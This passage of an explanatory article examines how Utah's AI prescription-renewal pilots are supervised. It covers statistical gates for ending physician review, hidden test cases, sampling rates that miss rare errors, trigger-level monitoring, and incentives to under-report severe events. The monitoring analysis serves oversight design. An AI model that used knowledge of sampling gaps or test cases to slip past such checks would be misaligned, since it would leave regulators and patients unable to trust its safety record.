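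The state's FAQ does not define the medication groups. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic lists paroxetine, donepezil and melatonin in one class, "Mental Health and Brain Health". If the groups follow these classes, easy melatonin renewals could help end advance review for paroxetine.

### What the gates can prove

To stay above 98%, Legion can have at most four disagreements in its first 250 cases. By chance, a system that agrees with physicians 97% of the time in the long run would still pass about one time in eight, and one that agrees 99% of the time would fail about one time in nine. Doctronic's 91% agreement in its first five months would have failed both Legion's gate and Nolla's.

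The larger problem is that most patients are easy cases. Suppose 12 of the 250 have a hard-stop condition, and the AI misses four of them but agrees with the physician about everyone else. Its agreement rate is 246 / 250, or 98.4%, so it passes despite missing a third of the patients who most needed a clinician.

Nolla's rule would catch that system, but a perfect record on 12 patients proves little. If the AI's true miss rate is m, its chance of detecting all 12 is (1 − m)^12. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

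m = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

An AI that misses 22% of hard-stop patients would still detect 12 in a row about 5% of the time, and one that misses 10% would do so 28% of the time. The upper limit on the miss rate falls to about 5% after 60 patients without a miss, and to about 1% after 300.

Even these limits assume that the reviewers notice every miss. In the Biro simulation, doctors overlooked about two-thirds of the errors in AI-drafted messages. At that rate, if two doctors reviewed each case separately, about 44% of errors would get past both. Nolla's second reviewer therefore helps, provided that neither reviewer sees the other's decision first.

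### Adding test cases

If 12 of every 250 requests come from hard-stop patients, a company would need 6,250 real requests to see 300 such patients. It can reach 300 much sooner by adding test cases. It should count each hard stop separately, because an assistant could be excellent at detecting pregnancy and poor at detecting mania. The state's summary lists five hard stops for Legion, so 300 cases of each would require 1,500 cases in total.

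The 300 cases have to describe different patients. Twenty rewordings of one message mostly repeat the same test, and in the ChatGPT Health study a single asthma case produced most of the missed emergencies. Invented patients may also describe their symptoms more clearly than real ones do, so the real miss rate could exceed 1%. Messages from past patients, with identifying details removed, make the test more realistic. The engineers who build the assistant should not see the cases beforehand, or they may tune it to pass those cases.

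Some test cases should go into the live review queue unlabelled, to test the clinicians too. Airports do something similar when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. Clinicians should know that such tests happen, and the software must keep any prescriptions in the test cases from reaching a pharmacy.

### Agreement and outcomes

Agreement between a physician and the AI does not prove that a prescription renewal was safe, because both may lack the same fact. For example, if a man's kidneys have worsened since his last blood test, both may renew his diabetes drug, metformin, at a dose that is no longer safe, and the case raises the agreement rate.

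To find such cases, the company has to follow up with patients. It could ask them after 30 and 90 days about side effects, hospital visits and whether they still take the drug, and check pharmacy records for changes. It also needs to compare them with similar patients who renewed their prescriptions through an ordinary clinic, since some people taking heart drugs will go to hospital whatever the AI does.

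About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents. This is only modest reassurance, because a patient has to connect the harm with the renewal and then tell someone. Even with perfect reporting, 250 renewals without a serious harm would be compatible with a true serious-harm rate of up to 1.2%.

### Monitoring after launch

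Random sampling finds common errors but often misses rare ones. Suppose a service renews 10,000 prescriptions a month and ten of those renewals are dangerous mistakes. A 5% sample has only a 40% chance of including any of them, and a 10% sample has a 65% chance. The company should therefore review a larger share of renewals for high-risk drugs and watch for other signs of trouble.

Handover rates are among the most useful signs if the company tracks them separately for each trigger. Suppose the suicide trigger normally fires for ten patients a month and then fires for three. The overall handover rate might barely change, but chance alone would produce a count that low for the suicide trigger only about 1% of the time. Fewer patients may have been suicidal that month, or a software change may have broken the detector, so someone has to read the conversations to find out which.

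Near misses are errors that somebody catches before they cause harm, as when a pharmacist notices the AI has renewed two drugs that interact. They are more common than injuries and reveal the same weaknesses, so the company should investigate each one. Complaints can also expose hidden problems. If three patients say nobody called them back, a handover may have failed even though the software recorded it as complete.

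The company should also compare results for different groups of patients. In PatientAgentBench, nine of the ten models scored lowest on clinical helpfulness for a group of transgender patients, although the differences were small. Real data may be too sparse to reveal such gaps. If 5% of 2,000 patients speak Spanish and 1% of those have suicidal thoughts, the company will see one such patient. It needs test cases in Spanish to learn whether the detector works for these patients.

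Nolla Health and Expect Fitness must send the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy monthly safety summaries and quarterly reports on agreement, hard stops, escalations and complaints. They must report a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach within 24 hours. After any such event, the AI stops acting alone and physicians go back to reviewing every case. Doctronic must also report complaints and any adverse outcomes it learns of, but its signed agreement sets no deadline.

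A service can return to full review only if enough physicians are available. If it makes 1,000 renewals a day and each check takes three minutes, reviewing 10% of them takes five hours of physician time a day, and reviewing all of them takes 50. A company that cannot find the other 45 hours at short notice has to pause renewals and send patients elsewhere.

### After a model update

Before releasing a new model, the company should run it and the old one on the full set of test cases and compare their results for each trigger. If the new model misses a hard stop that the old one caught, the company should not release it. Otherwise, the new model should run silently and go through a period of advance review, while the company keeps the old one ready to switch back to.

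Changes to the instructions, the classifier or the drug list also call for new tests, though a small change may need fewer. Under Doctronic's agreement, regular updates are expected, but an update does not require a return to the first phase. A company could therefore earn lighter supervision with one model and keep it after switching to another.

### Incentives

Utah's office says it writes the agreements so that companies gain nothing by escalating less. But the cost of full review could give a company a strong reason to reach the sampling phase quickly. If a physician costs $120 an hour and takes three minutes to check a renewal, each check costs $6, while Doctronic charges patients $4. On these assumed costs, the company would lose money on every renewal until it reached the sampling phase, when checking only 5% of renewals would reduce the average cost of review to 30 cents per renewal.

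An agreement rate can also make a cautious assistant look unsafe if it counts needless handovers as disagreements. Five needless handovers in 250 cases would then be enough to fail Legion's gate, just as five missed patients would. The state's summary does not explain how Legion's rate treats handovers. Doctronic reports separate agreement rates for accepted and denied requests, which is better. Regulators could go further by setting a strict limit on missed cases and no limit on needless handovers during the early phases.

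The 24-hour rule discourages companies from reporting severe events, since the report brings back full review. A company might be tempted to call a serious bleed "moderate". A written definition of "severe" would make this harder, as would direct reports to the state from patients, pharmacists and hospitals. The penalty for hiding an event should also be worse for the company than a return to full review.

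### Criticism of the Utah programme

In March 2026, *JAMA Health Forum* published an early critique of the Doctronic pilot. According to Stanford Law School's summary, the critique found limited evidence of the system's performance before launch and no plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's own findings. The state has since published results from the first five months and started an independent review. It also says outside evaluators will vet new proposals before approval. That would help with later pilots but comes too late for Doctronic's launch.

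An outside security test found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, and the state concluded that the pilot's safeguards substantially limit the risk to typical users.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to both the idea behind the pilot and the lack of consultation. It argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical assessment, and that patients without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) replied that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician reviewed every renewal. It also invited the board to examine data on agreement and escalation. In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*,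 Doctronic said it was following the process as designed.

The state's reply is convincing for the first phase, but the board's objection matters most once advance review ends. The letter requires "consistent safety" before that happens but gives no figure for it. The offer of data was also not entirely new, because the agreement signed in October 2025 already provided for sharing benchmark results with the board.

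In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy added that ordinary refills often get little scrutiny either, since covering clinicians approve many of them from a queue without closely checking recent tests. This comparison is fair because the AI should be judged against the care patients actually receive. But the office also conceded that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

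The same memo defended Doctronic's drug list on the grounds that it excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. It then proposed that patients on three blood thinners (apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel) should have current laboratory results on file before a renewal. They would also answer questions about bleeding, recent declines in health (such as signs of a brain haemorrhage), new painkillers and planned procedures, and any "yes" would send the request to a physician. The FAQ's list of contract changes doesn't include these safeguards, so it is unclear whether Doctronic has to follow them.
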